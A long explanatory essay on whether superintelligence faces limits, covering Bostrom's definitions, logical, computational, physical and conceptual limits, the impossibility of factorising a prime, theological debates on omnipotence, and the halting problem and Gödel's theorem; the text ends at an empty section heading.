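# Whether intelligence is limited by what a mind can experience or conceive, and whether logically impossible tasks set a ceiling on superintelligence

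## What superintelligence means and what a limit on it could be

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond the human level. Some people picture it as an unlimited mind that could solve any problem. There are two arguments that such a mind is impossible.

One argument is that a mind, however fast it thinks, can work only with what it can experience or conceive. On this view, a machine that learned everything it knows from human ideas might master the human world but never get beyond it.

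The other argument starts from tasks that nobody could do. A prime number has no whole-number divisors except 1 and itself, so no mind could split one into smaller factors. According to this argument, if no possible mind can do some tasks, then intelligence must have a ceiling.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss both ideas in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level. They describe an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems which learn mainly from human writing may stay inside human conceptual frameworks. They also list logic among the limits on any superintelligence, which they think would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Yet they think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if large collectives of AI systems are counted. So a person can accept that intelligence has limits and still expect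 machines to far surpass people. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what kind of limits they are and where they lie.

### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This excludes specialists such as AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi better than any person but can do nothing else. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) classes AlphaZero as a narrow or domain-specific superintelligence. The paper also quotes Bostrom's caveat that he was "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, so a machine with no inner life could qualify if it performed well enough. Someone who thinks experience is essential to intelligence therefore has to show that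 a mind without it would perform worse.

Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard for superintelligence than Bostrom did. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They restrict the experts to 2010 technology partly so that the experts cannot build a superintelligence themselves. A ceiling on intelligence slightly above the best individual human would rule out such a system.

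Bostrom described three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. He estimated that a simulated brain running at ten thousand times normal speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group, and it does best on work that can be divided into parts.

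Quality superintelligence is harder to picture. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes it as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, though not necessarily to do human tasks faster or better. Bostrom explained it with the example of chimpanzees and dolphins, which do not acquire complex language even under intense training, and would not with more time or more companions. He also pointed to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes although their minds otherwise work normally. Ordinary musical ability evidently needs special equipment in the brain. There may be other such talents that no human has had, and a mind with one of them could be as far above us in some field as we are above chimpanzees in language.

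The argument from experience bears mostly on this third form, quality superintelligence. If human concepts limit what a human-like mind can think, a sped-up human mind would reach that limit sooner and stop there, and a crowd of human-like minds would explore the ideas within it more thoroughly. Both could still be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, since much can be done within the limit. Only quality superintelligence requires thinking beyond it, and some philosophers doubt that there is anything beyond it to think. David Deutsch's claim of explanatory universality, for example, is that any mind able to create explanations can come to understand whatever can be explained.

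### Whether intelligence has to be a single quantity

Describing superintelligence as "above" or "beyond" human intelligence seems to assume a scale with people at one point and machines at another. The writer Kevin Kelly disputed that assumption on his site, The Technium, arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

His premise is well supported. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within the same domain, and argues that no single number captures general intelligence without arbitrary choices. Current systems fit this description. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tested leading models on questions people find easy, starts from the premise that models capable of highly technical work can still fail at tasks people consider simple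 or routine. Human abilities are uneven too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities shaped by selective pressures.

Even a ranking that everyone accepted would not determine whether progress is linear or exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of players' underlying strength. A program that gains 400 Elo points every few years improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time, so it is equally correct to call its improvement exponential.

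Kelly's conclusion does not follow, however, because we can sometimes compare two minds without putting them on a common scale. Suppose Ana scores 9 at mathematical proof and 3 at negotiation, while Ben scores 4 and 8. Which of them is more intelligent depends on how much each skill counts. But a machine that scores 12 and 11 is ahead of both, however the skills are weighted. If it scored 20 and 5 instead, whether it was ahead of Ben would depend on the weighting.

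*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how AI could change firms, turns this kind of comparison into formal definitions. It calls an AI "supercompetent" when, in every productive domain, the AI is more competent than the best human in that domain:

$$y_d^{M} > \max_i \, y_d^{i} \quad \text{for every domain } d,$$

where $y_d^{M}$ is the machine's competence in domain $d$ and $y_d^{i}$ is that of person $i$. The paper reserves "superintelligent" for an AI that dominates the "convex hull" of human capabilities, meaning every profile of abilities that one could get by mixing human profiles in any proportions. Neither test requires anyone to add up skill at proof and skill at negotiation.

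*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that intelligence is not one number and that gains in it can run into bottlenecks. But it argues that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not one number either.

The objection still applies to a different claim, that intelligence will speed up its own growth and explode. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom shifts between three meanings of "intelligence": the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a quantity along one dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. An equation in which intelligence grows in proportion to its present level requires the second meaning. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there may be no single variable to put into the equation. This is a fair criticism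 of some growth forecasts, but it doesn't affect questions about limits, which we can ask about each task separately.

For such questions the most useful meaning of intelligence is success at reaching goals across many kinds of task. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this idea a mathematical form, which Genewein and colleagues take as their guide:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

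Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment with its own rewards. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, although no computer could run it exactly. AIXI is best on the weighted average but does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and the weights depend somewhat on the choice of programming language.

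### Four kinds of limit

Some tasks are impossible because their descriptions contradict themselves. This is a logical limit, and greater intelligence cannot overcome it. For example, nobody can give five dinner guests a chair each when there are only four chairs, or factorise a prime into smaller whole numbers.

A computational limit is different, because the task makes sense and has an answer, but the answer is hard to find. For example, a delivery driver who wants the shortest round trip through 30 towns has about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible trips to choose from. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 140 trillion years, but better methods skip nearly all of that checking and can solve a problem of this size quickly. So a limit on one method may not be a limit on the task, and Genewein and colleagues point out that many of the known bounds describe only the worst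 case. For certain other problems, no procedure works in every case, however long it runs.

Physical limits come from the laws of nature and from missing information. After an ice cube melts on a table, no one can tell from the puddle which way up it was lying. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information and the finite precision of measurements as physical limits. They add that many experiments have to run in real time. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a biologist would still have to wait just as many days for a bacterial culture to grow.

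The remaining kind of limit is conceptual. A dog can learn the sound of its owner's car and when it usually arrives, but it cannot learn what a mortgage is, even with more time or information. The concept is outside the dog's conceptual repertoire, the set of all concepts that a mind has or could form with its present make-up. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this condition cognitive closure, and he thinks that humans are subject to it too.

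An absolute limit holds for every possible mind, while a relative limit holds for only some. The shortage of chairs is an absolute limit, but the dog's inability to understand mortgages is relative, since people understand them. Physical limits can be either. Nothing can travel faster than light, so that limit is absolute, but the limit on knowing how the ice cube lay is relative, because someone who saw it before it melted knows. Computational limits are often mixed, because the minimum number of steps a problem requires may be the same for every mind, while the number of steps a mind can carry out depends on its hardware. Only a relative limit can put one mind ahead of another. An absolute limit is the same for people and machines, and its existence alone is no reason to think it is near the human level.

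### Ceilings and headroom

The ceiling of a task is the best performance that any possible mind could reach on it. Headroom is the distance between that ceiling and the best human performance. A careful adult reading out a clearly printed telephone number makes practically no mistakes, so there is almost no headroom in accuracy. There is much more headroom in multiplying two fifty-digit numbers within a second, which a cheap computer does easily and no person comes close to doing.

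Ceilings would keep superintelligence near the human level only if they left little room above human performance on most of the tasks people care about.

A system's ability can appear to have a ceiling on one measure but not on another, so unlimited growth on some measure need not mean unlimited ability. Ord gives the example of reliability. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails about once in a hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right fails about once in a thousand. As the success rate approaches its ceiling of 100 percent, the average number of tasks between failures grows without bound, though both measures describe the same behaviour.

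Ord also separates the limits of intelligence itself from lower levels at which progress might stall. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and could still lose a game that favours its opponent. Well before that point, AI could be limited by the energy available from one star, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a shortage of training data. Any of these might hold machines back for a long time, but a mind with different hardware, methods or resources could go further, so none is a ceiling for every possible mind.

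### Experience, concept and model

According to the argument from experience, a mind cannot go beyond what it can experience or conceive. The argument assumes that to reason about a thing, a mind needs some state that stands for it. But "able to represent red" could mean that a mind has experienced seeing red, has the concept of red, or has an internal model of colour good enough to make correct predictions. Human colour vision and the machines that imitate it show that a system can have some of these without the others.

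A baby a few months old sees colours but has not yet formed the concept of a colour as a property that tomatoes and fire engines share. A vision scientist born with no working cone cells, the cells in the eye that make colour vision possible, sees only shades of grey. She can still have the concept of red, along with an excellent model that lets her predict which wavelengths people will call red and which shades they will confuse. But she lacks phenomenal knowledge, the knowledge of what seeing red is like.

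Most sighted adults experience colour and have the concept of it, but have only a rough model of how it works. Many would be surprised that a phone screen makes yellow from tiny red and green lights, without emitting any yellow light. A paint-shop machine that measures a scrap of wallpaper and calculates which pigments will match it has a useful but narrow model of colour, with presumably no experience of it and hardly anything that could be called a concept.

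The argument from experience therefore depends on which of three claims is meant. The weakest is that a mind lacks phenomenal knowledge of what it has never felt. Few people would dispute this, but Bostrom's definition does not require such knowledge. A stronger claim is that a mind cannot form concepts of things it has never experienced. The colour-blind scientist is a difficulty for this claim, unless her concept of red depends on the testimony of people who can see red. The strongest claim is that a mind cannot build working models without experience. The paint-shop machine looks like a small counterexample, although a defender of the argument can answer that sighted people designed the machine and decided what it should measure.

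## Whether the impossibility of factorising a prime limits intelligence

The argument from impossible tasks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An unlimited intelligence could do anything.
2. No intelligence can split a prime number into smaller whole-number factors.
3. Therefore, no intelligence is unlimited.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is simple arithmetic, so any objection has to be to the first. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not place the limit anywhere near the human level.

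Critics of religion use this kind of argument against the idea of an all-powerful God. Grim (2006), in *Impossibility Arguments*, gives a square circle and an even number between 2 and 4 as examples of things nobody could make. The second contradiction is obvious because the only whole number between 2 and 4 is 3, which is odd, whereas the contradiction in factorising a prime takes a little work to see.

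### Why nobody can split 97

Splitting 97 would mean finding two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product is 97. They cannot both be 10 or more, because 10 × 10 is already 100. So one of them would have to lie between 2 and 9, and every number from 2 to 9 is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7. It is therefore enough to try those four:

$$97 = 2 \times 48 + 1 = 3 \times 32 + 1 = 5 \times 19 + 2 = 7 \times 13 + 6$$

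Dividing 97 by 2, 3, 5 or 7 leaves a remainder, so 97 has no whole-number divisors other than 1 and itself. A child can check this in a few minutes. The check also rules out untried factors, such as 41 or 83, so a cleverer search could not find one that everyone else had missed.

Strictly speaking, the impossible task is to find a nontrivial factor of a prime, meaning a factor other than 1 and the prime itself. Factorising 97 into primes is possible, and the correct answer is 97.

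### What counts as a task

To measure anyone's ability at a task, an examiner needs an input and a condition that a successful output has to meet. In this case the input is a whole number $n$, and an output $d$ succeeds if it belongs to the set

$$W(n) = \{\, d : 1 < d < n \text{ and } d \text{ divides } n \,\}.$$

The set of nontrivial factors of 91 contains 7 and 13, but the set for 97 is empty because 97 is prime. If a mind's score is the probability that its output succeeds, every mind scores zero on 97, because there is no such factor to output. The task's ceiling is therefore zero, and no mind can outscore the best human on it.

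No mind can write 97 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, because 97 is prime, so the task can't be used to rank minds by intelligence. A superintelligence and a human would both fail at it, but this doesn't show that they are close in intelligence, since a goldfish would fail too.

The same thing happens in Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up an agent's expected rewards across all computable environments. Suppose one of those environments gives a reward only for a nontrivial factor of 97. Every agent's expected reward there is zero, so the environment adds nothing to any agent's total and doesn't change how the agents rank.

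A badly designed test can make impossible tasks look like a limit on ability. Suppose an examiner asks for a nontrivial factor of each whole number from 2 to 100. Of these 99 numbers, 25 are prime, so nobody can score more than 74 out of 99, or about 75 percent. Scores would level off there however much the candidates improved. If the examiner accepted "there is none" as the correct answer for a prime, the maximum score would rise to 100 percent without any change in the candidates' ability.

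With that change, the test also rewards the skill of recognising that a task is impossible. A candidate who answers "there is none" for 97 and can prove it is better at arithmetic than one who guesses 7 or one who keeps trying larger divisors.

Minds differ a lot in how quickly they can factorise a number or prove that it is prime. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can split it at once into 83 × 97. Neither a person nor a computer can split 8,053, because it is prime. Proving this by trial division takes 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89, which would take a person half an hour and a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

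Two well-known problems in computing differ from factorising a prime because they have answers. Very large composite numbers have nontrivial factors, but these may take too long to find. Every computer program either stops eventually or runs forever, but no algorithm can determine which for every program.

### The older debate about omnipotence

Theologians considered the problem of impossible tasks centuries before computers existed. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas asked what "all" covers in the claim that God can do all things. He argued that it could not mean only what created beings can do, because God's power extends further. He also noted that saying God can do everything within God's power is true but circular.

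Aquinas held that God can do everything that is possible "absolutely", meaning anything whose description does not contradict itself. Socrates can sit, because being Socrates does not conflict with sitting, but a man cannot be a donkey. Aquinas thought that contradictions fall outside omnipotence because there is nothing in them to be done, so excluding them implies no defect in God's power. He therefore thought people should say that contradictions "cannot be done" rather than that God cannot do them.

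Aquinas applied this to changing the past. If Socrates sat down yesterday, not even God can now make it true that he didn't, because Socrates would then have both sat and not sat. Nature cannot raise the dead, but the idea contains no contradiction, so Aquinas thought God could do it. In the terms used for limits on minds, changing the past is an absolute limit and raising the dead is a relative one. Aquinas also criticised people who confuse the two by judging that whatever is impossible for nature must be impossible for God.

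René Descartes disagreed with him about contradictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* article quotes his claim that God could have made it false that "twice four make eight". This view leads to trouble. If God could make 2 × 4 equal 9, then it is possible that God does so. But necessarily, if God makes 2 × 4 equal 9, then 2 × 4 is 9. Standard rules for reasoning about possibility allow the following step, where $\Diamond$ means "possibly" and $\Box$ means "necessarily":

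$$\Diamond p, \quad \Box(p \rightarrow q) \quad \vdash \quad \Diamond q$$

Descartes's view seems to imply that 2 × 4 could be 9, though he did not accept that result. Nearly all philosophers and theologians have rejected his view.

Rejecting it still leaves a harder puzzle, the paradox of the stone. Could God create a stone too heavy for God to lift? If so, God could not lift the stone, and if not, God could not create it, so either way there is something God could not do.

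In 1963 the philosopher George Mavrodes took up the puzzle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift, and tried to answer it the way Aquinas had answered simpler ones. He argued that because God is omnipotent, the stone would have to be too heavy for an omnipotent being to lift, which is a contradiction. Mavrodes called making such a stone a "pseudo-task" and said that failing at it shows no lack of power.

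*The Logic of Omnipotence* (Frankfurt, 1998), first published in 1964, replies to Mavrodes, who held that God need not be able to perform self-contradictory tasks. Frankfurt objected that Mavrodes supported this principle only with references showing that Aquinas had accepted it too. Frankfurt also showed that someone who agrees with Descartes that God can do the logically impossible can easily answer the puzzle of the stone. If God can do one impossible thing, by making a stone too heavy for God to lift, then God can do another and lift it.

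Most philosophers accept neither that way out nor the view behind it, but they have found a different fault in Mavrodes's answer. "Create a stone too heavy for an omnipotent being to lift" is contradictory, but "create a stone too heavy for you to lift" is not. Grim observes that he could make a mass of concrete too heavy for himself to lift, and in that sense he can do something that God cannot. One might object that these are different tasks, since Grim's concrete only has to be too heavy for Grim. Grim replies with an example from the philosopher J. L. Cowan, in which each student on a wilderness survival course has to build a boat that will hold its builder and that its builder can easily carry. Smith and Brown succeed and Jones fails. It seems natural to say Smith and Brown have done something that Jones has not, even though each boat had to suit a different person.

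Philosophers still debate the paradox of the stone. Bassford (2023), in *God and the Problem of Logic*, finds it especially troubling among theological paradoxes because it seems to put belief in God in conflict with the laws of logic alone.

### What carries over to intelligence

Aquinas's answer applies to the prime argument with little change. It is better to say that 97 cannot be factorised than that a superintelligence cannot factorise it. The second statement is true, but it can lead people to imagine a stronger mind that could.

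Descartes believed that God has power over what is true in arithmetic. Even if he was right, this would not help a superintelligence, because discovering such truths, however quickly, does not give a machine the power to change them.

The paradox of the stone has a counterpart for minds, which raises a more serious problem than the prime does. The task is to set up a chess position in which you cannot find the best move. A beginner can do this by placing the pieces almost at random, but a mind that always found the best move could not. Because some minds can do the task, it is not logically impossible in the way that factorising 97 is. So no single mind can do every task that some mind can do.

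Grim gives a similar example. No omnipotent being can make a snowflake fall without the effort of an omnipotent being, though weaker beings could. Likewise, a machine's proof of a theorem cannot count as people proving it without a machine's help. People may well care about unaided achievements, so this limits what a superintelligence could do for them.

Neither limit, however, would keep a superintelligence near the human level. The chess machine fails to baffle itself only because it is so good at chess, and it would still be very hard for anyone else to beat. Bostrom's definition allows for such failures because it covers only "virtually all domains".

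The paradox of the stone is also easier to escape for a machine than for God. The Internet Encyclopedia points out that a being who can lose its omnipotence could create the stone and stop being omnipotent, or keep its power by never creating it. The paradox arises for a God who is omnipotent necessarily and at all times, and nobody needs to claim that a machine's abilities are necessary or permanent. For example, a perfect chess program could delete half its code and then set itself a position it could no longer solve.

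The older debate also reveals a problem with defining an unlimited mind as one that can do everything it is possible for that mind to do. A pocket calculator would meet this definition, because whatever it cannot do is impossible for it. Philosophers of religion illustrate this problem with McEar, an imaginary being whose nature allows him only to scratch his ear. He would be omnipotent under a definition of omnipotence with the same form.

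Erik Wielenberg suggested a way round this in 2000, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He defined a being as omnipotent if there is nothing it is unable to bring about even partly because it lacks power. By analogy, an unlimited mind would never fail at anything even partly because it lacked intelligence. Such a mind still could not factorise 97 into smaller whole numbers, but that is because 97 is prime, not because the mind lacks intelligence. The calculator would not qualify, since it cannot write a play in large part because it lacks intelligence. The weakness of Wielenberg's definition is that "lack of power" is hard to analyse, and "lack of intelligence" is no easier.

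Theologians had a reason to keep looking for an exact definition of omnipotence, because God was supposed to have the greatest possible power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* article defines it as "maximal power". Superintelligence involves no such maximum, since a mind can be far more intelligent than people even if nobody can say what the greatest possible mind would be like.

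### Whether anyone claims that a superintelligence could do anything

The prime argument refutes the literal claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do anything, since one impossible task is enough to disprove it. But it is not easy to find writers on superintelligence who make that claim.

Genewein and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that a superintelligence would be omniscient or omnipotent. Ord rejects it too, writing that even an optimal reasoner would be neither. But he says that some writers on self-improving AI come close to this idea. They tacitly assume that improvement would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the resulting system as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational.

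In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) say that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence would have "practically unbounded" power, meaning that it could vastly outperform people in virtually all domains. This is much weaker than being able to do anything, so the impossibility of factorising a prime such as 97 is not a counterexample. Heninger and Johnson's objections to the assumption come from physics and the difficulty of prediction.

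Kevin Kelly describes a view closer to the first premise of the prime argument. On The Technium, he lists five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon, including that "intelligence can be expanded without limit". Kelly criticises that belief, so his list reflects what he thinks believers assume, and they might put it differently.

A mind could improve without limit and still be unable to do some things, just as the even numbers go on forever without including 97. It could solve harder mathematical problems every year, forever, and never factorise a prime. The prime argument therefore doesn't rule out unlimited intelligence in the sense of endless improvement, because endless improvement doesn't imply the first premise. Other arguments might rule it out, for instance because matter and energy are finite.

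Ord describes unstated assumptions, as do Heninger and Johnson, but none of them attributes these assumptions to a particular writer. On this evidence, the argument about primes is a fair correction to careless statements and some unrealistic models, but it does little to undermine the considered views of people who expect superintelligence.

The argument's defenders could make a better case by giving up on primes and asking how many ordinary wishes contain hidden contradictions. Suppose a company's owner asks an adviser to set salaries so that every employee earns more than the company's average. No adviser can do that, because an average cannot be lower than all the numbers that went into it. If many of the things people want are like this, a superintelligence would disappoint them more often than they expect. That is a reasonable point about how useful such a machine would be. But human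 advisers cannot grant those wishes either, and a better adviser would notice the contradiction sooner and ask what the owner really wanted. If the owner wanted salaries above the industry average, that would be possible, though perhaps expensive.

### Whether a mind with different concepts could split 97

Someone who believes in unlimited minds might also answer the prime argument by saying that 97 is impossible to factorise only for minds that think of numbers as people ordinarily do, and that a mind with other concepts might manage it.

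Mathematics seems at first to support this reply. The Gaussian integers are numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, which may be negative or zero, and $i$ is a number whose square is −1. Among them, 97 does split:

$$(9+4i)(9-4i) = 81 - 36i + 36i - 16i^2 = 81 + 16 = 97$$

The factorisation $97 = (9+4i)(9-4i)$ is nontrivial because neither factor is 1, −1, $i$ or $-i$, which divide every Gaussian integer just as 1 divides every whole number. So 97 is prime among the ordinary whole numbers but not among the Gaussian integers.

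But the original task is still impossible. It was to find a whole number between 1 and 97 that divides 97, and $9+4i$ is not a whole number. Someone trying to lay 97 square tiles in a complete rectangle, more than one tile wide each way, will always have tiles left over or a gap to fill, whatever anyone knows about $i$. A crow with no concept of number that pushed the tiles around at random would never make the rectangle either. People need concepts to state the task and to prove that it is impossible, but the tiles would not form the rectangle even if nobody had those concepts.

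Factorising 97 in the Gaussian integers is a different task from factorising it in the whole numbers. It has a solution, so minds can differ in whether they can do it. A person who knows about $i$ can find the factors, $9 + 4i$ and $9 - 4i$, in a few minutes and learn from them that 97 is the sum of two squares, 9² + 4², while a person who knows only the whole numbers cannot even state the task.

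Having more concepts does not make every such task possible, though. For example, 7 is still prime among the Gaussian integers. If 7 had a nontrivial factor $a + bi$, then $a^2 + b^2$ would equal 7. But the only squares no larger than 7 are 0, 1 and 4, and no two of them, even the same one twice, add up to 7.

Some wider sets of numbers make the task trivial. With fractions, for example, we can write 97 as 2 × 48.5, but every fraction except zero divides every other, so any nonzero fraction counts as a factor of 97.

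The reply from different concepts is therefore partly right about human judgements of impossibility. People often say that a thing cannot be done when they have considered only one version of it, and a mind with more concepts may find another version that serves their purpose. The owner with the contradictory salary plan was in that position. But the mind would have changed the question, and it should say so. If a machine were asked for a whole-number factor of 97 and returned $9+4i$ without explanation, its answer would be wrong.

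### Three questions about any proposed limit

The example of factorising a prime suggests that the first question to ask about any proposed limit on intelligence is whether it concerns a coherent task, one on which some output would count as success. Splitting 97 into smaller factors is not such a task, because 97 is prime, so we need not ask anything further about it. Finding a factor of a large composite number and predicting next month's weather are both coherent tasks, even if they turn out to be very hard.

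If a task is coherent, the limit may bind some minds more than others. Few people can repeat a string of fifty digits after hearing it once, but a cheap voice recorder can. That limit comes from human memory, so it gives no reason to expect the same difficulty in a machine. People can easily overlook this when every known mind fails in the same way and no machine can yet do the task. Aquinas criticised the same mistake in people who took the limits of nature for the limits of God.

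Lastly, a limit that applies to every possible mind can still lie far above human performance. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways in which a task can have little headroom. It can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. Many tasks that have a limit fit neither description. For example, no mind can be sure of sorting a million names into alphabetical order without looking at each of them. A person who read one name a second, day and night, would need more than eleven days just to read the list, while an ordinary laptop can sort it in a few seconds.

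## Problems that no algorithm can solve, or none can solve quickly

The case for a ceiling on intelligence is much stronger when it uses tasks that always have a right answer, unlike splitting 97 into smaller factors. For some of these tasks, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm, meaning no fixed step-by-step method, gives the right answer every time. For others, algorithms exist, but all the known ones can take far too long.

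### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, such as one that adds up a column of figures, and others run forever, such as one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1. Other programs are harder to judge. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, that there is no such number, is false. So a reliable way of telling whether programs stop would settle Goldbach's conjecture and many other mathematical questions.

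The mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no algorithm can do this for every program. The proof assumes that one can and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program P and any input. H always finishes, and it correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever" for P on that input.
2. The text of a program is only a string of characters, so a program can take its own text as input, much as a word processor can open a file containing its own code.
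3. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P stops when P's own text is the input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, so H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H was wrong again.
5. H is wrong about D whatever it outputs, so there can be no such program as H.

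Making H faster or cleverer would not help. But the proof assumes that H is a program, so a mind could escape it by doing something no program can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, considers this as far out of reach as breaking the laws of physics. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs every physical system. A quantum computer could simulate any such system, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly. If so, no physical device can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. This is a hypothesis about physics, not a theorem, but the evidence for it is good. If it is true, the halting problem sets an absolute limit, which applies to human brains too.

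### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case of it correctly. The halting problem is undecidable, and so are many other problems, because an algorithm that solved any of them could be used to solve the halting problem.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it doubles every number it receives. For any program P, we can write a new program that receives a number, runs P, and doubles the number if P finishes. The new program doubles every number exactly when P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes, which no program can do for every P. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows more generally that any property of a program's input-output behaviour is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

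Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor disprovable. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could derive theorems one by one.

The halting problem gives a short proof of a version of this theorem. "Program P stops" can be translated into a statement about whole numbers. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements, and proved for every program either that it stops or that it runs forever. A computer could then solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it reached one that settled whether P stops. No computer can solve the halting problem, so there must be some program that runs forever although the system cannot prove it.

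### What these theorems leave open

Each of these theorems rules out any single method that works in every case. People can still settle particular cases, and often do. Anyone can see that a program that only keeps adding 1 will never stop, and engineers can prove that many useful programs always finish. Fox makes the same point about Rice's theorem, which does not prevent an algorithm from deciding whether a particular function has a property.

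Fox mainly asks whether an algorithm could recognise an intelligent or well-behaved machine. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that none could do so in general, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Fox replies that Rice's theorem applies only to what he calls semantic traits, which depend only on a machine's input-output behaviour. Other traits, which he calls syntactic, depend partly on how the machine works. An algorithm can easily check for some of these, such as having exactly 50 internal states.

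Fox suspects that intelligence is a syntactic property because it depends partly on speed. He argues that if ChatGPT had taken a year to reply, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good its replies were. Any program can be slowed down with pointless loops that leave its outputs unchanged, so two machines could give the same answers even though only one is intelligent. If so, Rice's theorem does not apply to intelligence.

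This doesn't show that an algorithm could recognise intelligence, and Fox does not claim that it does. Some syntactic traits are undecidable too. For example, whether a program always replies within a time limit can be undecidable if questions can be of any length. If questions have a maximum length, a checker could in principle try them all, but there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 letters and spaces. These results limit what an examiner can find out about machines in general, not how intelligent a machine can be. An engineer who needs a guarantee can choose a design simple enough to prove things about.

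### Whether people can do what no machine can

Turing's proof can also be used to improve a machine. Suppose a checker called A always finishes and never makes a mistake, because it can output "don't know" as well as "stops" and "runs forever". Build D from A as before, and let D also loop forever if A outputs "don't know". When D runs on its own text, A cannot output "stops" or "runs forever" about it, since either would be a mistake. So A outputs "don't know", which makes D run forever, and A can be improved by adding this answer to it.

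Someone who follows this reasoning knows a fact about D that A could not determine. They could add that fact to A to make a slightly better checker, then repeat the process with the new one. Every error-free checker can be improved this way, so there is no best one. So although no mind could settle every case of the halting problem, none would reach a point where it could not improve further.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds are not machines. They argued that for any machine that derives truths of arithmetic from a consistent formal system, Gödel's method produces a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that a human mathematician can see is true. They concluded that no machine can match the human mind. If they were right, machines would have a limit in mathematics that people do not have.

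The standard reply is that the mathematician can see the sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. People can know this about simple systems, but a system that matched all of a mathematician's abilities would be so complicated that nobody could be sure it contained no contradiction. Gottlob Frege spent years on a much simpler system, meant as a foundation for arithmetic, before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. A machine can also prove that *if* the system is consistent, then the sentence is true, which is often all that the human knows.

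The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" as a human counterpart to Gödel's sentence. Everyone else can see that it is true. Lucas cannot consistently say so, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that he is less intelligent than everyone else.

Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, places a limit at the human level for a different reason. He models minds as systems that keep interacting with the world and changing, which on his account makes them more powerful than ordinary Turing machines, which are idealised computers. He then arranges minds in an infinite hierarchy and defines superintelligence as any level above the human one. He puts the upper bound of human-level intelligence at a class of problems called Σ₂. Roughly, these involve deciding whether there is some number $x$ for which a checkable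 condition holds for every number $y$. The difficulty of some of these problems grows faster than any computable function, so even exponentially growing computer power would not reach the next level.

A machine that cured diseases, proved theorems and ran companies far better than any person would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition without going up a level in Wiedermann's hierarchy. People don't routinely solve problems that ordinary computers could not solve with enough time, so even if Wiedermann's argument is correct, it would still allow a machine to far outdo people at everything they do.

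### Problems that take too long

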